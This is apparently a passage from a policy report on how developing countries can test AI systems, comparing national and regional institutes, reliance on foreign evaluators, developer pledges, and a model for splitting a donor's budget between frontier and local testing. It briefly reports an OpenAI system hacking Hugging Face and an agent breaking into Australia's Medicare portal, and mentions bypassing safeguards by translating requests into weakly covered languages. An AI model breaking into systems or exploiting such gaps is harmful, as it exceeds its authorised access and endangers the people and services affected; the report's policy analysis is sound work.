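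Ownership is harder to settle. If the ministry publishes the prompts, a university in Malawi can use them to build a better model, but so can a foreign company that gives nothing back. Amplify credits contributors as authors, which may help their careers but does not let them decide who uses the data. An agreement signed before the work starts could let local researchers use the prompts freely, charge large companies, and give contributors a say in later uses. Bhatia and colleagues add that developers should tell communities what they have changed, since technology companies have often consulted local groups once and not followed up.

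Finally, the participants may not resemble the people who will use the chatbot. Fourteen of Samiksha's 15 writers had been to university, and none was older than 36. Many representatives of the civil-society groups told the researchers, "We cannot speak on behalf of users." The Malawian ministry could recruit mothers in the waiting rooms of rural clinics, pay for their journeys, and let those who cannot read give their questions and opinions aloud.

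## Who should run the tests: national institutes, regional centres or reliance on others

To find out whether an AI system is safe, a government can set up its own institute, share a regional centre with its neighbours, rely on results from abroad, or leave the testing to the developer. Most developing countries would probably do best with a mixture. Foreign institutes with special access to the newest models can test them for dangerous abilities, and a regional centre can write tests in languages that several countries share. Each country still needs a few people of its own to check the systems it buys, and an official who can stop a launch.

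The table gives a rough judgement of how each arrangement would work for a typical developing country.

| Arrangement | Cost and staff | Access to models | Local knowledge | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National institute | Highest cost, with a full team of engineers, linguists and subject experts | Mostly released models | Strong, if it works with people outside the capital | Strong, if a law or contract gives it a say |
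| Regional centre | Shared cost, with one specialist team and a few testers in each country | Mostly released models, with more bargaining power than one small state | Good for shared languages, weaker for small ones | Advisory, unless member states agree otherwise |
| Reliance on foreign results | Low cost, with two or three officials who can question a test report | Whatever the foreign tester had, but only through its report | Weak | The government keeps its powers but may lack the evidence to use them |
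| Testing by developers | Almost no cost to the government | Complete | Weak in most languages | Complete over the model, but none over the clinic that uses it |

### The cost of an institute in every country

If each of Africa's 54 countries hired ten testers at $50,000 a year, the continent would need 540 qualified people and $27 million a year for salaries. A shared centre with 40 specialists, plus two testers in each country, would need 148 people and $7.4 million a year, or about $137,000 per country. These figures are illustrative and leave out computing, offices and payments to the communities that help. The difference in staff matters more than the difference in money because so few people can do the work.

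Sharing a testing centre saves less when tests must cover many languages. Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages, and the Masakhane African Language Hub works on 50 of them, its director said at a session summarised by Digital Watch. At the same session, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft asked how anyone could extend careful, community-led testing to thousands of languages and keep paying for it. A regional centre would have to leave out most of Africa's languages at first.

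Some small countries are building national bodies. Rwanda approved a national AI agency in June 2026 (Whitehead, 2026, *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency*). Eswatini has launched a standards centre, partly to make African businesses less dependent on foreign assessments (Omelo, *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*). A general AI agency will help with safety only if some of its staff have the time and skills to test AI systems.

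### Kenya's place in the safety network

Kenya has no full institute of its own, but it was the only African founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024 (KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*). Philip Thigo, the president's special envoy on technology, represented Kenya. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. India has a safety institute but is not a member.

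In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Thigo has described Kenya as the only member from the Global South. (Singapore also belongs to the Group of 77, but it is far richer.)

The network has produced joint tests and shared methods. Kenyan testers contributed the Kiswahili part of the 2025 exercise. In February 2026 the network published a list of good practices and open questions for automated evaluations. NIST, the American standards agency, announced the list in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). Kenya thus gets methods, and colleagues to consult, for much less than it would cost to develop the methods alone.

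Membership does not by itself give a country access to unreleased models. The 2025 exercise used two open-weight models, so Kenya could have run its part without any developer's permission. Membership also does not provide legal power. The International Science Council (2026) notes that Kenya has no dedicated AI law and relies on its Data Protection Act of 2019, which may not help a regulator who wants to stop a chatbot from giving bad medical advice. Foreign grants and multinational companies also pay for most of Kenya's AI research, which could make it awkward for Kenyan researchers to criticise a funder's product.

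### Two networks from 2026

The Global South AI Safety Research Network, which calls itself the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, is an alliance of research and civil-society groups. It launched at the New Delhi summit on 20 February 2026. Its founders include Digital Futures Lab in India, ITS Rio in Brazil, the Global Center on AI Governance and a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Urvashi Aneja, who runs Digital Futures Lab, said at the launch that many countries are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon, and that local groups can see risks that laboratory tests miss.

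Aneja announced five projects for the network's first year:

- benchmarks for multilingual AI
- a classification of harms related to gender, for use in a database of incidents
- guidelines for public procurement
- better methods of evaluation, including for effects on jobs
- tests of whether AI models help doctors and other health workers.

By May the network had sent a submission to the UN Dialogue to ask for independent evaluation capacity, according to Digital Futures Lab's *Announcing the Global South AI Safety Report* (2026). It had also announced a report on how people in the Global South build and use AI and what goes wrong, which it hopes to publish before the 2027 summit in Switzerland. The network is young, and its early results are more advocacy and plans than tests. It cannot give orders to companies or ministries, so its best chance of influence may be the procurement guidelines,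 which a ministry can copy into a contract.

The second network, the AI Capacity Development Network, has UN support and concentrates on capacity. It grew out of Guterres's proposal to link national centres and launched in Geneva on 5 July 2026. Kenya's member is a centre at JKUAT, a public university near Nairobi. Members contribute staff time, equipment and other help in kind. The listed areas of cooperation are skills, collections of models and examples of their use, computing power, data, institutions and policy, and responsible use, but not safety testing.

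So far the founding members have signed a cooperation framework, and the network plans coordinated courses and model policies for national centres. It could add testing fairly cheaply, since testers need the same computers and much of the same data. Kenya is well placed to try this, because its centre's director signed the framework on behalf of both Thigo's office and the university. Thigo's office therefore deals with both the safety network and the capacity network, and could ask the safety network to help train testers in the capacity network.

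Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras warned at the February launch that several AI safety networks were starting at the same time, including ones in Africa and China and at the UN. He wanted them to coordinate and to choose problems that no country can solve alone. Otherwise the same few African and Asian specialists could spend their time attending each network's meetings.

### An institute for the African Union

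*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the continent's policies and found that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute or office. Only 26.8% of the states with data had done anything concrete about the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. The paper proposes an African AI Safety Institute, an early-warning system with tests in at least 25 African languages, and a yearly forum on AI safety and security under the African Union.

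Orembo supports a regional institute operating through the African Union, because she doubts that every country could build its own. The institute could use existing agreements, such as the Union's data policy framework and AI strategy. She was still arguing for it in July 2026, so it has not yet run any tests. TechTrendsKE's *There Is Momentum for an African AI Authority* reports that a forum in Lomé discussed a related idea, an African AI authority.

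The strongest argument for a shared institute is that countries share languages. People speak Hausa in Nigeria and Niger, Swahili across much of East Africa, and Chichewa in Malawi, Zambia and Mozambique. One team could write and check a set of questions for several countries, although each country would have to add its own clinics, laws and treatment guidelines. An institute representing the whole continent might also get an answer from a developer that ignored Malawi's request for access.

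But if the institute found a chatbot unsafe, it could not normally make Malawi's health ministry delay the launch. Member states would also have to agree on who pays, where to base the institute and which languages to test first. A few governments that share a language could start testing AI together sooner. They could follow the example of the medicine regulators of Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia, which began reviewing applications together in 2013. Each country still made its own final decision, and other countries joined later.

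### How medicine regulators rely on one another

Few countries have the resources to review every new drug from scratch. The World Health Organization (WHO) therefore encourages reliance, in which a regulator gives significant weight to another's assessment but makes its own decision and remains responsible for it. This differs from recognition, in which a regulator accepts another's decision.

Suppose WHO has assessed a malaria tablet that a company wants to sell in Malawi. Under WHO's collaborative procedure, the company lets WHO share its full assessment and inspection reports with the national regulator in confidence. The regulator aims to decide within 90 days of receiving them. It can accept WHO's judgement of the clinical evidence and the laboratory data on quality, along with the findings from its factory inspection.

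The national regulator still checks that the tablet is the one WHO assessed, with the same ingredients from the same factory. It also considers whether the tablet will stay stable in the local climate, whether patients can understand the leaflet, and whether the drug suits national treatment guidelines. Once the tablet is on sale, the regulator collects reports of side effects and looks for fakes.

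A similar division could work for AI. A regulator in Malawi could accept a British finding that a model can write attack code. It would then check locally that the supplier is offering the version Britain tested, that the model's answers in Chichewa are accurate, and that the clinics it refers patients to are real. After launch, someone would have to collect reports of harm.

Some countries already rely on foreign approvals of medical AI. Google's eye-screening software had a European approval that Thailand accepts, but Thai officials could not tell from the approval how many of the pictures taken by their nurses the software would reject.

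### Where the comparison fails

A regulator can rely on a foreign approval only if a foreign authority issues one. Companies generally need approval to sell a drug, but they can release most AI models without it. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing, so other governments have no American approval to rely on. European rules for high-risk systems may eventually provide something closer to an approval.

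Medicine regulators can also read the whole file, but reports on AI models may contain trade secrets or describe how to carry out an attack. Under the American order, the tests of cyber capabilities are classified. The order provides for officials to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not mention foreign governments. A regulator in Accra might therefore learn that a model had passed, but not what the testers asked it.

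AI models are also less stable products than drugs. A drug company that changes its recipe has to tell the regulator, but an AI company can retrain a model, rewrite its hidden instructions or connect it to new tools overnight. Last month's test results may then no longer apply to the system in use. Drugs also work in broadly the same way in most people, whereas a model's accuracy and refusals can vary greatly between languages.

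WHO assesses medicine regulators, which helps small countries decide whose reviews to trust. Nobody assesses AI safety institutes this way, and some have openly national aims. According to NIST, the American centre takes part in the international network partly to promote approaches that "reflect American values", and will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" there. A country that relies on the centre's measurements has little say in what it measures, even though those measurements may be excellent.

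### Who can test a model before its release

American officials get early access through agreements with developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

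By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Developers often give it versions with weaker safeguards or none, so its testers can find out whether a model that refuses to write attack code is unable to or only unwilling, which an ordinary user cannot tell. The testers can also work in classified facilities and bring in experts from other agencies. Their evaluations mainly cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), so even with full access to the results, Malawi would learn little about how models behave in Chichewa.

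The June order adds a second route, for models with advanced cyber capabilities:

1. Officials develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberspace.
2. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
4. If the model does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
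5. The developer and the government may choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a company planned to give a model to selected banks on 1 March and to everyone on 1 May, officials could have it from 30 January. Every step that involves a developer is voluntary, but a company may hesitate to refuse because the American government delayed the release of Fable 5.

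Outsiders know little about how this works in practice. The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised its voluntary AI testing framework, but did not disclose the document, the measures or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not published the framework on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Large companies had read it by then, but the White House had largely left out open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). That omission particularly affects developing countries, because many hope to build on open models.

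Orembo points out that safety institutes elsewhere also depend largely on voluntary arrangements with the companies. A country that joins the international network gains contacts who have such arrangements, but each company still decides who gets access.

### What developers have promised

Developers can test a model at every stage of its training and correct the faults they find. But they also have the most to lose from a bad result, and they rarely know local conditions, such as how a rural clinic works. Governments have tried to reduce both problems by asking developers to make public promises.

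The promise most relevant to low-resource languages came from the New Delhi summit. On 19 February 2026 India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, two voluntary pledges. Fortune (2026) reported that under the first, companies will publish anonymised, combined data on how people use their systems. India's IT ministry said this would "generate evidence that supports policymaking" on jobs, skills, productivity and economic change, as quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. Under the second, companies will strengthen "multilingual and contextual evaluations", meaning tests of how well their systems work in different languages, cultures and settings.

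Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI among the pact's signatories. None of the companies listed is Chinese, although Chinese open-weight models are popular in the Global South and the small Qwen model did badly in African languages.

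Bhatia and colleagues call the multilingual pledge the first of its kind and credit it to years of research and advocacy, but note that it is not binding. There is little public evidence that companies have kept it. Abhishek Singh of the government's IndiaAI Mission hoped the Global South network would help companies comply, and the network's benchmark project follows from the pledge, but nobody appears to have published a check of each company's compliance.

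Good scores in independent tests don't prove that a company has kept the pledge. When outside researchers tested GPT-5.6 Luna, it handled risks almost as well in ten African languages as in English. That is encouraging, but OpenAI might have achieved the result through its own multilingual testing or simply by building a better model. A company could show that it had kept the pledge by publishing which languages it tested, how many native speakers judged the answers, what failed and what it changed.

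The White House obtained a different promise on 29 September, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, accept independent audits and have a board committee review reports on their internal controls. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

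Independent audits would help other countries if the auditors published enough detail. The need for outside auditors is clear from a New York Times report that Duball cites. According to the report, OpenAI's staff raised concerns about the security of its models months before one of its systems hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The company ignored them while its executives pressed for faster testing.

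### What a country outside these arrangements can still test

A government without special access can use an ordinary paid account to test any model sold to the public. It can measure how often the model gives wrong medical advice in Chichewa, invents a clinic or complies with a dangerous request. An ordinary account isn't enough to measure what a closed model could do without its safeguards. The company might also suspend an account that sends hundreds of requests about weapons, so testers should ask for permission in advance.

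Testers can do much more with open-weight models. They can download one, remove its safeguards, examine its internal activity and keep an exact copy so that they can compare results from year to year. This work requires computers and engineers, which a regional centre or the UN-backed network could share. Open-weight models also most need local tests, because small ones deteriorate the most outside English.

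Governments without early access cannot test unreleased models, including ones like the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal. For dangers from such models, they depend on the developer and the few institutes with early access, and on prompt warnings from both. They can at least ask each company and institute in advance for a named contact, and give each an address that somebody checks every day.

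Governments can negotiate better access to the systems they buy. Before signing a contract, a health ministry can require the supplier to allow testing, hand over conversation records with patients' details removed, and give 30 days' notice before changing the underlying model. A small buyer may not get all of this from a large American company. But many suppliers are local firms or charities that build a service on someone else's model, and they may need the contract enough to agree. These suppliers can't show how the model works, but they can let the ministry's testers try a new version before patients use it.

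## How to divide a limited budget between the two

A donor with $100 million for AI safety and capacity-building has to choose how much to spend on frontier testing and how much on testing and adapting systems locally. The best split depends mainly on how much harm each kind of spending could prevent, how often somebody fixes the faults that local testers find, and what other donors already pay for. All three are uncertain, so the donor also needs a rule that does reasonably well when the estimates are wrong. The best rule is probably to guarantee a minimum for each kind of spending and include money for evaluation in every capacity-building grant.

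### Best effort, weakest member or sum of efforts

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes three types of public good by how contributions determine supply. The supply of an ordinary public good is the sum of all contributions, the supply of a best-shot good is the largest single contribution, and the supply of a weakest-link good is the smallest. If three countries put in 2, 5 and 9 units of effort, they get 16 units of an ordinary public good, 9 units of a best-shot good and 2 units of a weakest-link good.

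The economist Scott Barrett applied these ideas to international problems in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Discovering a vaccine is a best-shot good. US researchers developed the polio vaccines for Americans, and people now use them around the world. Eradicating a disease such as smallpox is a weakest-link good, because a single country where it survives can reinfect the rest. Cutting greenhouse gases depends on the sum of all countries' efforts, because a cut has the same effect wherever it takes place.

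The type of good affects how strongly countries are tempted to let others pay. A country that cuts its contribution to a weakest-link good may reduce the supply for everyone, including itself. With a best-shot good, every country except the largest contributor can stop paying without reducing the supply. Hirshleifer therefore expected the shortfall to be smallest for weakest-link goods and largest for best-shot goods. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same pattern in experiments.

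Frontier testing is close to a best-shot good. Once one institute has shown that a model can write working attack code, a second institute that repeats the test adds little, which is a reason to concentrate money on a few excellent testers. Some duplication is still worthwhile, because a second team may find a danger the first missed. Restraint by developers, however, is a weakest-link good. If five companies hold back a dangerous model and a sixth releases a similar one with open weights, everybody is exposed.

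A country may pay for a best-shot good by itself if it expects to gain more than the whole cost. Barrett gives the polio vaccines as an example, and the United States may have a similar motive for testing whether AI can attack its power grid. But no rich country gains enough from a vaccine against a tropical disease to pay for it alone. Barrett cites an estimate that in 2000 only 10% of global research money went to the 90% of the disease burden that affects the world's poorest people. Tests of AI medical advice in Tigrinya are likely to be neglected for the same reason.

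With most local testing, total protection depends on the sum of countries' efforts. A test in Chichewa protects people in Malawi and some of its neighbours, but does little for people in Brazil. If one country does no testing, its own people bear most of the added risk.

Rich countries have a selfish reason to pay for tests of whether models refuse dangerous requests in languages such as Twi or Somali, though not for tests of advice about malaria. Someone who wants help with a weapon can translate the request into the language in which the model's safeguards are weakest. If the answer is coherent enough to use, that weakness puts people everywhere at risk.

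Reporting incidents is another weakest-link problem. Barrett describes how Chinese authorities kept the SARS outbreak secret, which prevented other countries from protecting themselves, and how the disease then spread around the world within weeks. A country that cannot notice or report an AI agent attacking its computers might similarly leave others unprepared. Countries have an incentive to contribute to a weakest-link good, but a poor country may be the weakest link because it cannot afford to contribute. Others then have to pay on its behalf, as they did for part of the campaign against smallpox.

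In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) apply all three types to AI. They treat shared standards for safety assessment as a sum of efforts, and technical breakthroughs as best-shot goods. They also recommend basic safety and monitoring capabilities wherever people develop or deploy AI, arguing that unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. That argument is strong for dangers that cross borders but weaker for mistakes that stay in one country, such as a chatbot sending women to the wrong clinic.

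### A worked example with $100 million

The type of public good shows who is likely to underpay, but not how much each aim should get. For that, the donor has to compare how much harm the next million dollars would prevent in each use. Suppose the donor spends *s* million dollars on frontier testing and *c* million on local testing and adaptation, so that *s* + *c* = 100. A simple model of the harm avoided is:

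A(1 − e^(−s/50)) + w × r × B(1 − e^(−c/50))

- A is the most harm that frontier testing could prevent.
- B is the most harm that local testing and adaptation could prevent.
- r is the share of locally found faults that somebody fixes.
- w is the extra weight the donor gives to harm to poorer people, with 1 meaning no extra weight.

The two exponential terms make each million less useful than the one before. In either use, the first $50 million prevents 63% of the harm that spending could prevent, and the next $50 million raises this to 86%. The figure of 50 is an assumption that keeps the example simple.

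The donor has found the best split when the last million prevents as much harm in one use as in the other:

(A ÷ 50) × e^(−s/50) = (w × r × B ÷ 50) × e^(−c/50)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

s − c = 50 × ln(A ÷ (w × r × B))

Suppose frontier testing could prevent twice as much harm as local work (A = 2B), somebody fixes every fault, and the donor gives no extra weight to poorer people. The donor should then spend 50 × ln 2, or about $35 million, more on frontier testing than on local work. That puts about $67 million into frontier testing and $33 million into local work. If somebody fixes only half the faults, local work prevents less harm, and the best split is about $85 million for frontier testing and $15 million for local work. The whole budget should go to frontier testing when A is more than about 7.4 times w × r × B, and to local work when A is less than about a seventh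 of w × r × B.

The best split also depends on the size of the budget. With A = 2B, a donor should spend the first $35 million on frontier testing and divide the rest equally between the two. A donor with only $30 million would spend nothing locally, while one with $500 million would spend about 53% on frontier testing. Two donors with the same beliefs could therefore announce very different priorities.

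A low r, meaning that many faults go unfixed, has the uncomfortable effect of moving money away from the countries with the weakest institutions. But donors can raise r by paying for engineers to correct faults, lawyers to write repair deadlines into contracts, and an official with the authority to delay a launch. In the example, a donor could spend up to $17 million of the $100 million on raising r from a half to one and still prevent at least as much harm as with the full $100 million and half the faults left unfixed.

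### What the model leaves out

Small changes to the model can reverse its advice. All the splits below assume that A = 2B.

| Assumption | Frontier testing ($ million) | Local testing and adaptation ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 67 | 33 |
| Somebody fixes only half of the locally found faults | 85 | 15 |
| Harm that local work prevents counts three times | 40 | 60 |
| Harm to poorer people counts three times, and they would suffer half of the frontier harm | 57 | 43 |
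| Others already spend $100 million on frontier testing | 17 | 83 |
| Half the benefit of frontier testing depends on local staff | 50 | 50 |

The third and fourth rows differ in how they treat harm to poorer people. The original formula gives extra weight only to harm that local work prevents. But an engineered virus or an attack on hospital software would also hurt people in poorer countries, so a consistent donor would give extra weight to the harm to them in A. The model also leaves out benefits other than avoided harm. Adapting a chatbot to a new language may help people who had no such service before, and a donor who cares about this should include it in B.

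Of the changes in the table, money from other donors makes the largest difference. The basic case assumes that nobody else pays for anything. If other governments already fund $100 million of frontier testing and the donor's money would extend that work, the donor should give most of its budget to local testing. If others spend more than about $135 million on frontier testing, the donor should give its whole budget to local testing. Large existing budgets for local work would instead shift the donor's money toward frontier testing. A foundation should therefore find out what governments already spend on each aim before it copies their priorities, even if it shares their view of the dangers.

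A is the hardest quantity to estimate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that even specialists disagree about priorities within safety research. Suppose a donor thinks A is probably half of B, but sees a small chance that it is 20 times B. If that chance is 1%, the average value of A is about 0.7B, and the best split is 41% for frontier testing and 59% for local work. If the chance is 10%, the average is 2.45B, and the best split is 72% for frontier testing and 28% for local work. Nobody has good enough evidence to tell a 1% chance from a 10% chance, so two careful donors could reach opposite conclusions.

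One kind of spending can also make the other more useful. Suppose half the benefit of frontier testing depends on local staff who can act on a warning, and more of them can do so as local spending rises. The first part of the formula becomes:

A(1 − e^(−s/50)) × (1 − ½e^(−c/50))

With no local spending, the donor would now get only half the benefit of the frontier tests, and the best split in the basic case moves to exactly 50 to 50. Money for frontier testers can also help local testers, if it leads to software that makes local tests cheaper. Some spending may cause harm. Blomquist and colleagues warn that safety research can make models more capable, and engineers who adapt a model to a new language can weaken its safeguards.

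The formula covers a single period, so the model does not handle irreversible harm well. A donor who gives local testing too little this year can give it more next year, although that comes too late for patients who have died, but a donor who neglects the test that would have stopped an engineered pandemic may have no chance to correct the mistake. Waiting for firm proof of the danger carries the same risk, as Tanner and colleagues highlight in the UN Panel's report.

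One could raise A to allow for this, but any figure would be arbitrary. It would be more practical to pay first for tests for irreversible harms and review the rest of the budget every year. The donor should still change the local budget slowly, because testers who lose their jobs in a bad year find other work, and a ministry may need several years to replace them.

### Four rules for dividing the money

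A donor who cannot estimate A can still compare simple rules. The next table uses the same model to test three rules in three situations. In the first, local work could prevent twice as much harm as frontier testing, after allowing for w and r. In the other two, frontier testing could prevent twice or ten times as much harm as local work. Each percentage is the share of achievable protection the donor would lose by following the rule instead of the best split.

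| Rule for $100 million | Split between frontier and local | Local work matters twice as much | Frontier testing matters twice as much | Frontier testing matters ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority for frontier testing | 100 to 0 | 56% | 12% | 0% |
| A minimum of $20 million for each, with the rest going to frontier testing | 80 to 20 | 26% | 2% | 4% |
| Equal fixed shares | 50 to 50 | 3% | 3% | 20% |

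A split of about 65 to 35 would lose no more than about 12% in any of the three situations. But these percentages do not measure the amount of harm. If the value of local work is held fixed, the 20% loss in the last column is about three times as much harm as the 56% loss in the first situation. A donor who fears the largest disasters might reasonably lean further towards frontier testing.

Strict priority means funding everything useful under one aim before spending anything on the other. It suits a very small budget, or an emergency such as a newly discovered danger in a widely used model. It is a poor rule for a large fund with uncertain estimates, because a donor who chooses the wrong aim loses more than half the achievable protection.

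A guaranteed minimum protects each aim from a bad estimate and leaves the rest of the budget flexible. The minimum has to be large enough to be useful, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has found. Its safeguards inspections of nuclear sites check that states are not making weapons, and its technical cooperation work helps developing countries use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and industry. The IAEA reports that this help reached 151 countries and territories in 2024. Members have to contribute to the regular budget, which pays for inspections, but contributions to the Technical Cooperation Fund are voluntary.

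Members met 95% of that fund's target in 2024, but the target was too low to cover what countries wanted. In a draft statement in March 2025, the Group of 77 (2025) complained that unfunded projects that year were worth about €59 million, nearly 60% of the size of the fund. Two months later, in a statement to the agency's budget committee, the Group of 77 (2025) asked for the target to grow at least as fast as the regular budget. A similar link in an AI fund would stop frontier testing from growing while local testing stood still, but it would also raise both budgets when only one needed more.

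Fixed shares are easy to announce but hard to measure. The Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in developing countries, has two aims that resemble those of an AI fund. Mitigation, or cutting greenhouse gases, benefits every country. Adaptation, or preparing for effects of climate change such as floods and droughts, mostly helps the people who live near a project. In 2014 the Fund's board decided to spend half the money on adaptation, and at least half of that in the least developed countries, small island states and Africa, according to Climate Funds Update (2026).

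Whether the Green Climate Fund has kept to its equal shares for mitigation and adaptation depends on how one counts loans. At face value, its projects were split equally in July 2026, a balance it first reached in 2025 after years of spending more on mitigation. But adaptation received 60% of the money when officials counted only the part of each loan that amounts to a gift, called its grant equivalent, according to the Fund's *Portfolio dashboard* (2026). The board uses grant equivalents for its target, so by its own measure the Fund spends more on adaptation than it planned. Another Climate Funds Update (2026) publication notes that nobody has defined "balance", although the word appears in many official decisions.

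Projects that serve both aims make the counting even harder. At the end of 2025 they made up 108 of the Fund's 336 active projects, and Climate Funds Update found that the criteria for dividing their cost were unclear. An AI fund would face the same problem when a ministry used one set of speech recordings both to adapt a chatbot and to test it. Officials who were short of their testing target could count the full cost of the recordings as testing.

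The Fund's guaranteed minimum for vulnerable countries has worked better. These countries have received 65% of the adaptation money in grant equivalents, above the promised 50%. A country's place on a list is much easier to check than a project's purpose. An AI fund could likewise guarantee part of its local budget to countries with few testers, and publish the list of those countries.

Even if a fund divides its budget correctly, the money may not have been paid out. By July 2026, the Green Climate Fund had paid out $6.9 billion of the $20.4 billion it had committed. International organisations ran 264 of its 359 projects, and national bodies ran 57. If an AI fund worked this way, foreign agencies could receive most of the money meant for local testing and leave few trained testers behind.

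The remaining rule is to include evaluation in every capacity-building grant. A ministry that received $1 million for a maternal-health chatbot would get another $100,000 to pay midwives and linguists to test it, and to repeat the test when the supplier changed the model. The IAEA similarly builds safety standards into its wider programmes for countries that adopt nuclear technology, according to Wiaterek and colleagues. They contrast this with the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost more than $2 billion and never operated, to show what can happen when planners ignore local risks. One plant is weak evidence, and the Chernobyl disaster and a change of government, both in 1986, also counted against opening the plant.

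Under this rule, the people who pay for the test also control the system, so they are more likely to fix the problems they find. In the model, the rule raises r as well as c. But a ministry that tests its own chatbot has a reason to pass it, so the donor should pay an independent group to repeat some of the tests. A fixed percentage can also be too small or too large. Ten per cent of a $50,000 grant would hardly pay for a useful test, while 10 per cent of a $50 million data centre would be more than its testers needed. The evaluation money should come on top of the grant, or governments may see testing as a condition that reduces their aid.

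Grants of this kind don't pay for frontier testing, so a donor who cares about both aims would need to combine two of the rules. Out of $100 million, the donor might guarantee $30 million for frontier testing and $30 million for capacity-building grants that include evaluation. The other $40 million would go each year to whichever aim had the stronger case. To decide, the donor would need to know what others were paying for and how many faults had been fixed. Participants in the forum that Tanner and colleagues convened generally wanted more data from real deployments, which would help with counting the fixes.

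### Who should pay

Someone has to provide the $100 million before it can be divided, and many groups in the Global South want richer states to pay more. They appeal to "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from the UN's 1992 climate convention. Under this principle, all countries share a duty to act, but those with more money and more responsibility for the problem have to do more. Blomquist and colleagues trace the principle to developing countries' fear that limits on emissions would slow their industrial growth, and they see a parallel in the worry that safety requirements could delay the benefits of AI.

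The Global Digital Justice Forum, a civil-society coalition, asked in its submission to the UN consultation for the principle to become a "ground norm" of AI governance. It based this on solidarity and the lasting damage it believes the digital economy has done to the Global South. Its four priorities included both safety and capacity-building. It wanted international public finance for a network of AI research centres in developing countries, because private investors avoid high-risk, low-return projects. It also wanted compulsory risk assessments before anyone uses a high-risk system, because it thought voluntary commitments had failed.

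The case is strongest for frontier testing. The companies that build the most capable models create the danger and earn the profits, and most of them are in rich countries, which would also gain a great deal from prevention. The campaign against smallpox received about $98 million in international assistance over roughly ten years, according to figures Barrett cites. The same estimates put the value of eradication to the United States alone at $150 million a year, mainly because it no longer needs to vaccinate people. Yet the poor countries where the disease survived paid two-thirds of the cost of eliminating it within their borders, and Barrett calls other countries' voluntary contributions "miserly".

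Rich countries' self-interest is a weaker reason for them to fund local testing, because most of the benefit stays in the country that does the testing. One could reply that people everywhere are better off when nobody suffers, and Barrett made a similar argument about human rights in a later book, *Why Cooperate?*. Anomaly (2009), in *Book Review*, objected that if outsiders are harmed by knowing about an abuse, governments could benefit them just as much by covering up massacres as by preventing them. Fairness is a better reason to help Malawi test its chatbot. Malawians bear the risk of a product that others designed and sold, and the same money would be a far greater burden on their government than on a rich one.

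The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, offers a way to set the amount. Under amendments agreed in 1990, richer members pay developing countries the "agreed incremental costs" of complying, meaning the extra cost of replacing the harmful chemicals. For AI, a ministry would pay what it already planned to spend on a chatbot, and richer states would pay the additional cost of testing it properly. Officials would have to guess what the ministry would have spent anyway. The treaty also restricts trade with countries that stay outside it, and Barrett credits the combination of payments and restrictions with bringing developing countries in. No AI fund has such a restriction, and the states most likely to refuse to join such a fund are potential donors.

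It is also hard to say how much each state owes. If countries shared a $100 million bill in proportion to their computing power in the largest AI clusters, the United States would pay $75 million, China $15 million and everyone else $10 million. But China usually speaks alongside the Group of 77 as a developing country, and the American government opposes UN governance of AI. Without the United States, the same formula would raise only $25 million. Blomquist and colleagues add that calling safety a shared global responsibility could weaken the pressure on the leading companies and states. Governments could keep that pressure on by charging developers the cost of frontier tests and using public money for local work.

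Compulsory payments are not fully reliable either. The United States and China owe 45% of the IAEA's annual budget and have increasingly paid late, according to The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*. In June 2026 the agency's head warned that it might soon be unable to meet its legal obligations. The column's writers, two former Australian officials, also warn that relying on voluntary extra money can give donor countries too much influence over what an agency does. In an AI fund, a donor worried about cyberattacks could pay for one frontier test after another while the local budget stayed the same.

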